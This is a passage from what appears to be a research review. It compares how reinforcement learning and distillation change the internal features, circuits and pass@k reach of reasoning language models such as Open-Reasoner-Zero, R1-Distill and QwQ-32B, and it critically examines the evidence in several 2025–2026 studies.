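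Setting these features to zero in the RL models turned between 14% and 46% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing them at a high value in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers. The effects also appeared on LogiQA and PIQA, two benchmarks that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthened a small set of general-purpose features that bring it into use.

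The features clearly affect the answers, but the experiment may make their effect look more specific than it is. It used only questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, so zeroing the features could only lower the RL model's score, and amplifying them could only raise the base model's. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so a base model answering at random would correct 25% of its mistakes. Amplifying the features corrected 36% in the smaller model but only 12.5% in the larger one. PIQA has two options, so random answers would correct 50%, more than the 28% and 33% that amplification corrected.

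The paper doesn't report the effect of zeroing or amplifying an equal number of randomly chosen features, or the effect on whole benchmarks. Either result would help show whether these particular features matter. Features that merely help a model commit to one of the options could also be selected on all five benchmarks.

### Following RL from checkpoint to checkpoint

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to teach Tic-Tac-Toe to three small instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B). They wanted an SFT baseline, but their SFT models only repeated the prompt, so the study has no matched comparison. The study's strength is that the game is small enough to list every position and its best moves.

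The researchers applied SAEs to each checkpoint and measured how cleanly the models' representations separated boards by various properties. Their score compares the variation between groups of boards with the variation within each group, so a high score means clean separation. These are the scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at layer 12:

| Property of the board | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
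|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced block | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 12 |

The prompt directly shows the turn and the stage of the game, whereas strategy and symmetry take some working out. RL changed which of the easy properties dominated at this layer and did little for the harder ones. The model still represented the turn, which scored above 5,000 in some later layers. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL reorganised information the model already had without adding or removing any.

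The scores come from t-SNE, a plotting method that distorts distances, so their exact sizes mean little. But the GRPO models played much better, choosing a best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models using the same answer format. So a big improvement in play didn't require obvious new concepts, at least in a simple game.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured the region of activation space that a concept occupies, describing it by a central direction, an angular spread around that direction and a range of lengths. In one case study, they tracked 18 school mathematics concepts, such as addition and minutes, during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 problems. The central directions hardly moved. At the last layer they examined, only seven of the 18 spreads changed by more than 0.005, and by far the largest change was for "minute",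 from 0.711 to 0.594.

The RL run taught the model very little, raising its accuracy from 51.2% to 53.6%, and there was no SFT run for comparison, so this result adds little evidence that RL changes models only slightly. Even the result for "minute" is fragile, because the spread depends only on the most extreme of 50 samples. Elsewhere in the paper, leaving out the most extreme 5% of samples shrank the spread by 17% to 29% on average, which is more than the 16% change for "minute". Tang and colleagues present the findings from their case studies as hypotheses.

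### States in distilled models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* compares three R1-Distill models, trained by imitation and with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with their base models, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. None of these pairs compares SFT with RL. The paper records activations at the end of each sentence and fits a statistical model that switches between a few states, each with its own rule for what comes next.

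The most consistent result is that switching became less random in all four pairs. The paper's score for this is zero if every state is equally likely to come next, and it rose from 0.48 to 0.60 in the Llama pair, for example. But the score adds little to two simpler measurements. In every model it lies within 0.02 of

$$p_{\text{stay}} - \frac{1}{K}$$

where *p*<sub>stay</sub> is the chance of remaining in the same state and *K* is the effective number of states. The scores rose for different reasons. The distilled Llama stayed in a state longer, with *p*<sub>stay</sub> rising from 0.70 to 0.82. The two distilled Qwen models were no more persistent than before on average, but used about twice as many states.

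The paper suggests that rewards for whole attempts encourage a model to stick with one strategy, but three of its four reasoning models never received such rewards. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 R1 traces, the number of states rose but persistence fell. Imitation alone can evidently reorganise the states, and the suggested role of RL remains untested. QwQ-32B changed in the same general direction as the students, which is mildly encouraging for using the students as proxies, but it also had an imitation stage.

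### From a larger change to a different mechanism

The evidence suggests that SFT, as developers usually run it, changes more weights than RL and adds more new features. These differences don't imply that a student reasons by a different mechanism. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes thousands of weights but leaves the network computing exactly the same function.

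New features don't settle how a model reasons either. A student may need many of them just to reproduce its teacher's phrasing, and Ma and colleagues' tests show how easily such features can be mistaken for reasoning features. Shi and colleagues could check this by zeroing the features that only the SFT model has. If the model still did mathematics as well as before and only its style changed, the large number of new features would be weak evidence about how it reasons. Their published interventions cover only the features they linked to RL. Experiments that trace circuits or steer behaviour give more direct evidence about mechanism than counting features does.

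It is also unsafe to infer from preserved features or mostly unchanged weights that a model works as it did before. A model can keep a representation and start using it differently, as the distilled Llama did with its base model's backtracking direction. It can also hold information without using it. Simple classifiers could perfectly distinguish impossible Tic-Tac-Toe boards from legal ones using the GRPO models' activations, but the models kept playing as if the impossible boards were ordinary. A small percentage of changed weights also leaves plenty of room for new mechanisms. RL changed 14% of R1-Zero's weights, which is about 94 billion, more than the largest R1-Distill model has in total.

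## Whether imitation adds reasoning mechanisms while RL reuses existing ones

To reason well, a model must be able to carry out steps such as checking a sum or splitting a problem into cases, and must take each step at a useful moment. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues call the ability to carry out a step a mechanism and a rule for when to use it a heuristic. They conclude that RL mostly teaches heuristics for mechanisms the base model already has, while distillation installs new mechanisms.

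If they are right, a researcher who works out how a distilled model checks its arithmetic may be describing a mechanism that an RL-trained model with the same base doesn't have. Two other studies, one of attention heads and one of features, provide much weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues' method, constructive model diffing, measures how much of the gap between a base model and a reasoning model they can close by adding a few interpretable parts to the base model. It has four steps:

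1. *Sort the sentences.* The researchers collect traces from the reasoning model, average its activations over each sentence, and train a very small SAE on the averages. Ordinary SAEs have thousands of features. These have between 5 and 50, with at most three active per sentence, so they work like a clustering method. A language model then reads sample sentences and names each category. The categories for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions".
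2. *Find where the models part.* The base model reads the reasoning model's traces on 9,794 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. If a trace continues with "Wait" where the base model's top choice was "Therefore", that position becomes a training example. The SAE assigns it to a category.
3. *Train a vector for each category.* The base model's weights stay fixed. At each of these positions, the researchers change its activation *h* at one layer to

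$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\, v_c$$

where *v*<sub>c</sub> is the vector for category *c*, and a small network computes the strength α from *h*. Training adjusts the vectors and the small network to make the reasoning model's actual next token more likely.

4. *Run the hybrid.* The base model answers new questions while the reasoning model reads along. From the reasoning model's activations, a classifier works out which category's vector to add, if any. At all other tokens the base model writes unaided.

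The hybrid thus gets its timing from the reasoning model and its ability to carry out each step from the base model. The researchers score it by the share of the gap it recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

One example asks for the largest value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| when |*ax*² + *bx* + *c*| is at most 1 for every *x* between 0 and 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got it wrong. With steering vectors from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, it reached an answer of 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1, and gave the correct answer of 17, though it never proved that 17 was the maximum. Steering affected about 12% of the tokens, so the base model generated most of the words in this self-correction without steering.

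### RL against distillation at 32 billion parameters

The method covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Only at 32 billion parameters do an RL-trained model and a distilled one start from the same base. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL from base) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
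| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

The RL hybrid gained 20.7 of a possible 34.7 points, while the distilled hybrid gained 5.4 of a possible 36.5. The two reasoning models scored about the same, so a difference in ability can't explain this gap. On 500 questions, the gains amount to about 100 extra correct answers for the RL hybrid and 27 for the distilled one, a difference far too large to be noise.

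Across the pairs, Venhoff and colleagues report that hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones. The matched case shows a smaller contrast than these averages, but it deserves more weight because the other pairs differ in their base models too:

| Reasoning model | Base model | Tokens steered on MATH-500 (%) | Most common category, with its share of steered tokens |
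|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.9 | Algebraic manipulation, 36% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.9 | Substitution and computation, 19% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | Stepwise analysis, 29% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 12.2 | Performing calculations, 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 12.0 | Metacognitive self-prompts, 23% |
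| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 | Restating the question, 23% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | Problem restatement, 82% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 23.4 | Evaluating expressions, 41% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | Arithmetic computation, 27% |

The distilled hybrids recovered less even though they received more steering. In the matched case, R1-Distill's vectors were active on almost twice the share of tokens that Open-Reasoner-Zero's were, so rare classifier firing doesn't explain the lower recovery.

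The researchers also cite the category vectors' training loss, which was far lower for the purely RL-trained models than for the others. This means that adding a vector was usually enough to make the base model predict what the RL-trained model wrote next, but often not enough to make it predict a distilled model's text.

Venhoff and colleagues describe the two findings as independent, but each depends on the same vectors. If the vectors fit a distilled model badly for any reason, both the loss will be high and the hybrid will do badly.

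### QwQ-32B looks more like the distilled models

QwQ-32B was trained with imitation and then RL, so it can be used to test whether later RL erases the effect of imitation. The published 11% average for distillation matches the individual results only if QwQ-32B is counted as a distilled model. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%, which puts QwQ-32B at roughly 20%, somewhat above the distilled models but far below the RL-trained ones.

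In an earlier version of the conference abstract, Venhoff and colleagues count five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, so they must have grouped QwQ-32B with the RL-trained models. In the final abstract, they put it in its own category. Counting it as RL-trained would lower that group's average from 76% to about 65%, still far above the figure for distilled models.

The QwQ-32B result gives some support to using distilled models as proxies, because most large reasoning models seem to be trained with both imitation and RL. If an early imitation stage has a lasting effect on how a model reasons, a distilled student could resemble those models more closely than Open-Reasoner-Zero does. But the result comes from one model, and the Qwen team has published little about how much of each kind of training it had. A large RL stage after a small imitation stage, as in Qwen3's flagship, might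 give a different result.

### The earlier version reached a different conclusion

In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues released a version of the paper with four distilled models and QwQ-32B, which they then described as trained directly with RLVR. These were the shares of the gap their hybrids recovered:

| Reasoning model | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 17.7 |
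| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.1 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.8 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.9 | 91 |

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adds little evidence here because the larger base models could already solve most of it. The 81.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2. The smallest distilled model scored below its own base.

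The researchers initially concluded that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and that distillation may mainly teach the same thing. The final version keeps the claim about RL, now with four models that had no imitation stage, but reverses the claim about distillation.

Recovery on MATH-500 for the same distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fell from 57% in the first version to 15% in the last. Part of the fall comes from a higher score for the reasoning model, which widened the gap, but the hybrid's score also dropped, from 74.6% to 66.4%. The old hybrid score would have recovered about 37% of the final version's gap. The final 15% is therefore better understood as the result of one set of vectors than as a limit on what Qwen2.5-32B can do without new weights.

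Several changes to the method could account for the difference. The October hybrid had an extra "bias" vector, trained on randomly chosen stretches of whole traces and applied throughout, to capture general traits such as writing in the first person. At each steered position, the researchers also tried several steering strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. In the final version, a small network sets the strength from the base model's own activations, so the reasoning model no longer picks among candidate tokens. The final version is therefore a cleaner test of what the base model can do.

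The October ablations, which removed or scrambled one part of the hybrid at a time, show how much the bias vector mattered. They used QwQ-32B on MATH-500:

| Version of the hybrid | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4 |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2 |
| Bias vector and trained vectors, categories chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |
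| QwQ-32B | 86.4 |

The full hybrid gained 21 points over the base model. The bias vector alone, which has no information about timing, accounted for 13.4 of them, and choosing the right category at the right time added about seven. As the researchers argue, the table supports the idea that reasoning models learn *when* to use their abilities, but a general push towards careful, explicit working seems to have contributed more than selecting the right next step.

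These scores are also somewhat noisy. Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% in one October comparison and 63.4% in another, with the same prompt and benchmark.

### Missing mechanisms or weak vectors?

A high recovery rate is easier to interpret than a low one. If vectors and timing are enough to close most of the gap, the base model must already be able to carry out most of the necessary steps. A low rate could mean that the base model lacks the steps or that the vectors were too crude to trigger them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and there are several reasons to take it seriously.

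The researchers trained the vectors on traces cut off at 2,048 tokens, but DeepSeek's training examples were on average more than twice as long. The vectors for distilled models may therefore mostly reflect the opening of long traces, where the model restates the problem and makes its first attempt, and much less of the later checking and reconsidering. Open-Reasoner-Zero tends to write something closer to an ordinary worked solution, so the cut-off probably affected it less.

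Some of the categories also look unhelpful. On MATH-500, 82% of the steered tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got the vector for restating the problem, 17% got one for "metacognitive markers", and less than 1% got one for numerical computation. Steering almost entirely toward restating the problem and stock phrases is unlikely to make a hybrid much better at mathematics, whatever the base model can do. This is less of a problem in the matched 32-billion-parameter comparison, because its most common category was evaluating expressions.

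A high training loss could also reflect unfamiliar wording, much as stock phrases can be mistaken for reasoning in SAE features. The vectors are trained to make the base model predict the reasoning model's exact next token. R1's style, with its "wait", "hmm" and long asides, is further from what Qwen would write than the output of a Qwen model trained only with RL. The base model could therefore have a working checking mechanism and still assign a low probability to the words R1 uses to introduce a check. Wording is a weaker explanation for the low benchmark scores, since a hybrid can get an answer right without R1's phrasing. But vectors that mostly learned phrasing may be worse at improving answers.

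A vector at a single layer is also a very limited tool. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapters were tiny too, but by acting throughout the model they recovered most of the gain from a small set of R1 traces. Their result suggests that a very small change can still be too complex for a handful of vectors at one layer to reproduce. If distillation only changed how existing components respond to each other, a single vector could miss it, and whether to call that change a new mechanism is partly a question of definition.

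The difference in prompts is less of a concern. In the final version, the base model and the hybrid were told only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to work step by step. The missing instruction could have widened the gap. However, the October version asked the base model to explain its reasoning step by step, and Qwen2.5-32B scored about the same on MATH-500 with either prompt.

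The claim about RL is better supported, but all four purely RL-trained models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family. They share one team, one algorithm, one reward scheme and one family of base models, so the finding that RL reuses existing mechanisms may not hold for other RL-trained models. Even in the matched case, 40% of the gap remained, which could be due to weak vectors, mechanisms that RL built, or both.

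The experiment gives good evidence that Qwen2.5-32B can already do much of what Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B does, and that the same simple method does not reproduce R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It gives only moderate evidence that the distilled model has mechanisms its base lacks. In their summary for general readers, Venhoff and colleagues write that imitation had taught the models "genuinely new skills". This is too strong, because the result rests on the method failing to reproduce those skills.

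### Attention heads that come and go

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for new mechanisms more directly by tracing circuits of attention heads before and after training. Their method compares two runs of a model. In one, the text begins in the style the researchers want to explain, and in the other it begins in a contrasting style. For each connection from a component *u* to a later component *v*, the method estimates how much the connection contributes to the difference in the model's output:

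$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot \bar{g}_v$$

Here *z*<sub>u</sub> and *z'*<sub>u</sub> are the outputs of *u* in the two runs, and the last term measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the input of *v*, averaged over a series of steps between the runs. A connection scores highly if the output of *u* differs between the runs and that difference affects the predictions. The researchers keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. They call a head emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

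One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same public set of mathematics problems using either SFT on reasoning traces or GRPO, and traced circuits every 100 steps. New attention heads accumulated under SFT. About half had appeared by step 100, most stayed until the end, and they clustered in the middle and later layers. Under GRPO, a smaller set of heads kept changing, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. The final set was small and overlapped little with the SFT heads. At a late checkpoint, it contained only one head.

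The released R1-Distill models fit the SFT pattern. After distillation, about two-thirds of the base model's heads stayed in the circuit, as did all of the layers' other main components, and many new heads joined them. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation adds specialised parts to the base model, while GRPO mostly makes better use of what the base model already has. This closely matches Venhoff and colleagues' final conclusion.

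The contrasting texts used to find the circuits were opening phrases, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for reasoning models and something more like the start of a textbook solution for base models. A head that helps a model begin in a chatty first-person style would therefore count as emergent even if it played no part in solving the problem. Distillation teaches this style directly, while there is no particular reason GRPO would, so the method could find more new heads in distilled models simply because their responses open differently.

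To check whether the heads matter for reasoning, the researchers disabled 5 to 10 at a time in two distilled models and tested them again:

| Model and heads disabled | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
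| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues cite the 1.5-billion-parameter model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 as an example of the damage from disabling the emergent heads. That is a fall from nine correct answers out of 30 to eight. The falls were larger on AIME 2025 and on AMC, an easier mathematics competition than AIME, but disabling the base model's old heads lowered the AMC and GPQA scores more than disabling the emergent heads did. In the larger model, disabling the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 12 correct answers to 16, and so did disabling the old heads.

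These results don't show that the emergent heads do anything special for reasoning. Disabling the trivia heads completely destroyed the smaller model's performance, so a collapse after disabling a few heads doesn't necessarily mean that those heads do the reasoning. The researchers also report near-total collapse after disabling about ten emergent heads in their own SFT models, and that result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

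The evidence on the GRPO heads is no clearer. Park and colleagues took the heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school problems and changed their strength in the base model. Making them 1.3 times as strong raised the score on MATH from 56% to 60%, but halving their strength raised it to 63%. Since both changes raised the score, it probably doesn't measure what the heads contribute. Halving their strength did lower the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four correct answers to one.

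SFT introduced more errors than it fixed, often by replacing short algebra with long detours. The GRPO run on grade-school problems improved all three mathematics scores early on, then lost part of the gain. Because SFT harmed the model here, its results are doubtful evidence of what DeepSeek's much longer and more successful distillation does inside the R1-Distill models.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SFT again accumulated heads, this time in the early and middle layers. But later in training GRPO also recruited many heads, spread over many layers, a pattern they describe as closer to SFT. They suggest that a weaker base model has less to reuse, so RL has to build more widely across the network. If so, whether RL reuses or adds mechanisms may depend on the base model as much as on the training method. This would also fit Venhoff and colleagues'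 RL results, which all come from Qwen models that are strong at mathematics before any reasoning training.

Results from Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, also suggest that the number of heads in a circuit is a poor measure of how much reasoning machinery a model has. The model's circuit contained many more heads with reasoning off than with it on, even though its AIME 2024 score fell from 80% to 30%. Park and colleagues interpret the extra heads as compensation. They found no heads that the model used only with reasoning on.

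### Features unique to distilled models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, one of the earliest studies of distilled models' internals, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from R1's traces and half from general web text. To find features unique to one model, they used the same kind of score that Shi and colleagues later used, in which 0.5 marks a feature that both models share equally.

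Most features were shared. The features unique to the distilled models included some for self-reflection, where the model flags a possible mistake and often writes "wait", and some for verifying a computation, such as running through a test case by hand. The 14-billion-parameter pair had the highest average score, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger students may develop more new features.

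They then removed features associated with words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively" and measured how strongly each model still favoured those words. The distilled model favoured them much less than before, while the base model hardly changed. However, they had chosen features with scores above 0.5, which by definition have larger vectors in the distilled model, so removing them was always likely to affect that model more. And because they measured a preference for particular words, the result can't show whether removing the features disrupted a mechanism for reflection or just a habit of writing "wait".

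When Baek and Tegmark steered a distilled model by strengthening a self-reflection feature, its answer to "What is the next number in the sequence: 1, 2, 3?" grew from 289 to 970 words. The unsteered model confidently answered 6, while the steered model invented multiple-choice options, went back and forth over them, and settled on the option for 4. Strengthening a deductive feature shortened the solution to a system of three equations from 842 words to 461 without changing the answer. These are single examples rather than measured success rates, but they show that the features can change a distilled model's behaviour.

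Some features unique to the base models also responded to reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these merely detect the word "wait", since strengthening them didn't make the base model correct itself more. That is a sensible test, and its result, like the backtracking direction that worked only in the student, suggests that distillation adds a connection the base model lacks.

The comparison didn't include an RL-trained model, so it can't show whether that connection is specific to distillation. R1-Zero also learned to write "wait" and reconsider its answers, and a crosscoder trained on R1-Zero and its base might well have found a self-reflection feature too. Shi and colleagues' matched crosscoders make it likely that imitation adds more new features overall than RL does, but they don't show whether the features for reflection and checking are among those that RL doesn't add.

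### What could decide the question

The existing comparisons all confound imitation with the choice of teacher. Unlike Open-Reasoner-Zero, R1-Distill learned by imitation, and the text it imitated came from R1, a much larger model with a different base. To separate the two effects, researchers could sample correct traces from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, fine-tune a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on them until it scored about as well as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and build a hybrid for the fine-tuned model.

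If the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap, as it did for Open-Reasoner-Zero itself, imitation as such wouldn't add mechanisms, and the low figure for R1-Distill would come from R1's text. If it recovered only about 15%, imitation would change the model in a way that RL doesn't, even when the traces are the same. The first result seems more likely because in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, a network that imitated an RL-trained network became much like it, though a digit classifier is very different from a 32-billion-parameter language model.

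Testing a second pair with a shared base, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero, would also help. Neither model is among the nine pairs, and a different team trained Oat-Zero with a different algorithm. If Oat-Zero's hybrid also recovered most of its gap and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's didn't, the result would no longer depend on one family of RL-trained models.

Neither experiment can prove that a base model lacks a mechanism, because a better vector might always bring it out. Proving that would require finding the mechanism in the distilled model and showing what it does. A researcher could plant an arithmetic error in a half-finished solution and record how often three models catch it: the base model, the base model with the best available checking vector, and the distilled model. If only the distilled model usually catches the error, the researcher could then copy its weight changes into the base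 model a few heads at a time. If a small set of copied heads let the base model find errors that no vector could make it find, distillation would have added a checking mechanism. Running the same search on an RL-trained model with the same base would show whether RL had built one too.

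## Whether the two kinds of model search for solutions differently

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce a different solution each time. By sampling hundreds of solutions to one problem, researchers can see how many approaches a model tries and whether any of them works. They can use this to test the argument that RL only strengthens what the base model already does occasionally, while imitation can add something new. The results also matter for studies of exploration or backtracking in distilled models.

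### Measuring reach

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large *k*, pass@k measures a model's reach, meaning how many problems it can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

Sampling exactly *k* answers gives a noisy result, so researchers sample a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

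$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* of the *n* answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gets 4 of 256 answers right on a problem. Its pass@1 is 4/256, or 1.6%, its pass@8 is 12%, and its pass@128 is about 94%. A benchmark's score is the average pass@*k* over its problems.

One model can be more accurate than another but solve fewer questions when both are given many attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) give an example with three questions in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of them half the time. The first has the higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but its pass@256, the expected share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, is about 85%, while the second model's is almost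 exactly 100%.

No finite number of samples can prove that a model cannot solve a problem. If all 256 sampled answers are wrong, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. In a sample that size, a strategy the model uses once in a million attempts will almost always look the same as one it never uses.

### The claim that only distillation extends reach

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, and made similar comparisons in programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the models they were trained from overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at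 *k* = 128.

Yue and colleagues also compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero with their shared base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero began well ahead of the base, but the base eventually overtook it. The distilled model stayed clearly above the base throughout. They conclude that current RL methods limit a model to problems its base can already solve, while distillation can extend that range by introducing a teacher's reasoning patterns.

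The RL-trained models' lower randomness explains only part of the gap. The researchers raised these models' sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, until the outputs were as random as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, an RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from could also solve 19 of them.

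Another test measured the perplexity of the RL-trained model's responses under the base model, which is the exponential of the base model's average loss per token. The perplexity was low, which suggests that the base model could easily have written the responses. But the test covered only two problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, a low value can hide a decision that the base model would rarely make.

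To follow the change during training, Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
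| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised accuracy on new problems by 15 points and lowered reach by less than one point. The next 300 raised accuracy by only three points and lowered reach by more than four. A comparison of six RL algorithms also found little loss of reach, with pass@256 on the new problems between 67.0% and 69.7%. The evidence here therefore supports the claim that RL fails to extend reach more strongly than the claim that RL must reduce it.

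### Lucky guesses

Pass@k checks only final answers, so a model can score by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program that picked answers at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. If base models guess more widely than RL-trained ones, lucky guesses could explain part of their lead at large *k*.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

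Even the base model's published examples show how hard such judgements are. In one response that the paper presents as correct, the model is asked how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. Later it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. The final method is sound, so the answer isn't a blind guess, but a strict grader would reject the response.

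Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because it is nearly impossible to guess code that passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross there too, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Guessing could still affect the exact size of the base model's lead in mathematics.

### Longer training and newly solved problems

The RL runs may also have been too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times and ended 14 points more accurate on those problems than on new ones. Training too long on too few problems may therefore explain some of the loss in the range of problems the model could solve. When they sampled 32 answers per question during training instead of 8, pass@128 improved, but the base model still scored higher. They leave open whether much larger runs could outperform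 the base model.

*ProRL* (2025) makes the opposing claim that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". However, *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ProRL model started from an R1-Distill checkpoint, so the result concerns RL after imitation. A long RL run from a base model, on varied problems of graded difficulty, would better test what RL can add by itself.

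*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing RL's gains into two kinds. It classifies problems that the model gets wrong in a single attempt before RL and gets right afterward. If the model solved a problem at least once in 16 samples before RL, the paper counts the improvement as *self-distillation*, because RL has only made an available answer more reliable. If all 16 samples failed, it counts the improvement as *capability gain*.

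They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on ten mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Self-distillation accounted for most of the progress at every size, but every model also had some capability gain. This makes the claim that RL teaches nothing new look too absolute, though failing 16 attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Many capability gains could therefore be answers that the untrained model could already reach. The measure can also miss real gains, such as when a problem goes from impossible to solvable once in 50 attempts.

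Nath and colleagues also added hints during RL training. When the model failed every attempt at a problem, their method added a hint to the prompt and let it try again. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, giving a general direction without the solution itself. Hints raised pass@k, and training with them improved average mathematics scores by up to four points over ordinary GRPO, even without hints at test time. The model still wrote its own solutions, but some of the knowledge came from the hints, so the limit on RL depends partly on the information developers provide.

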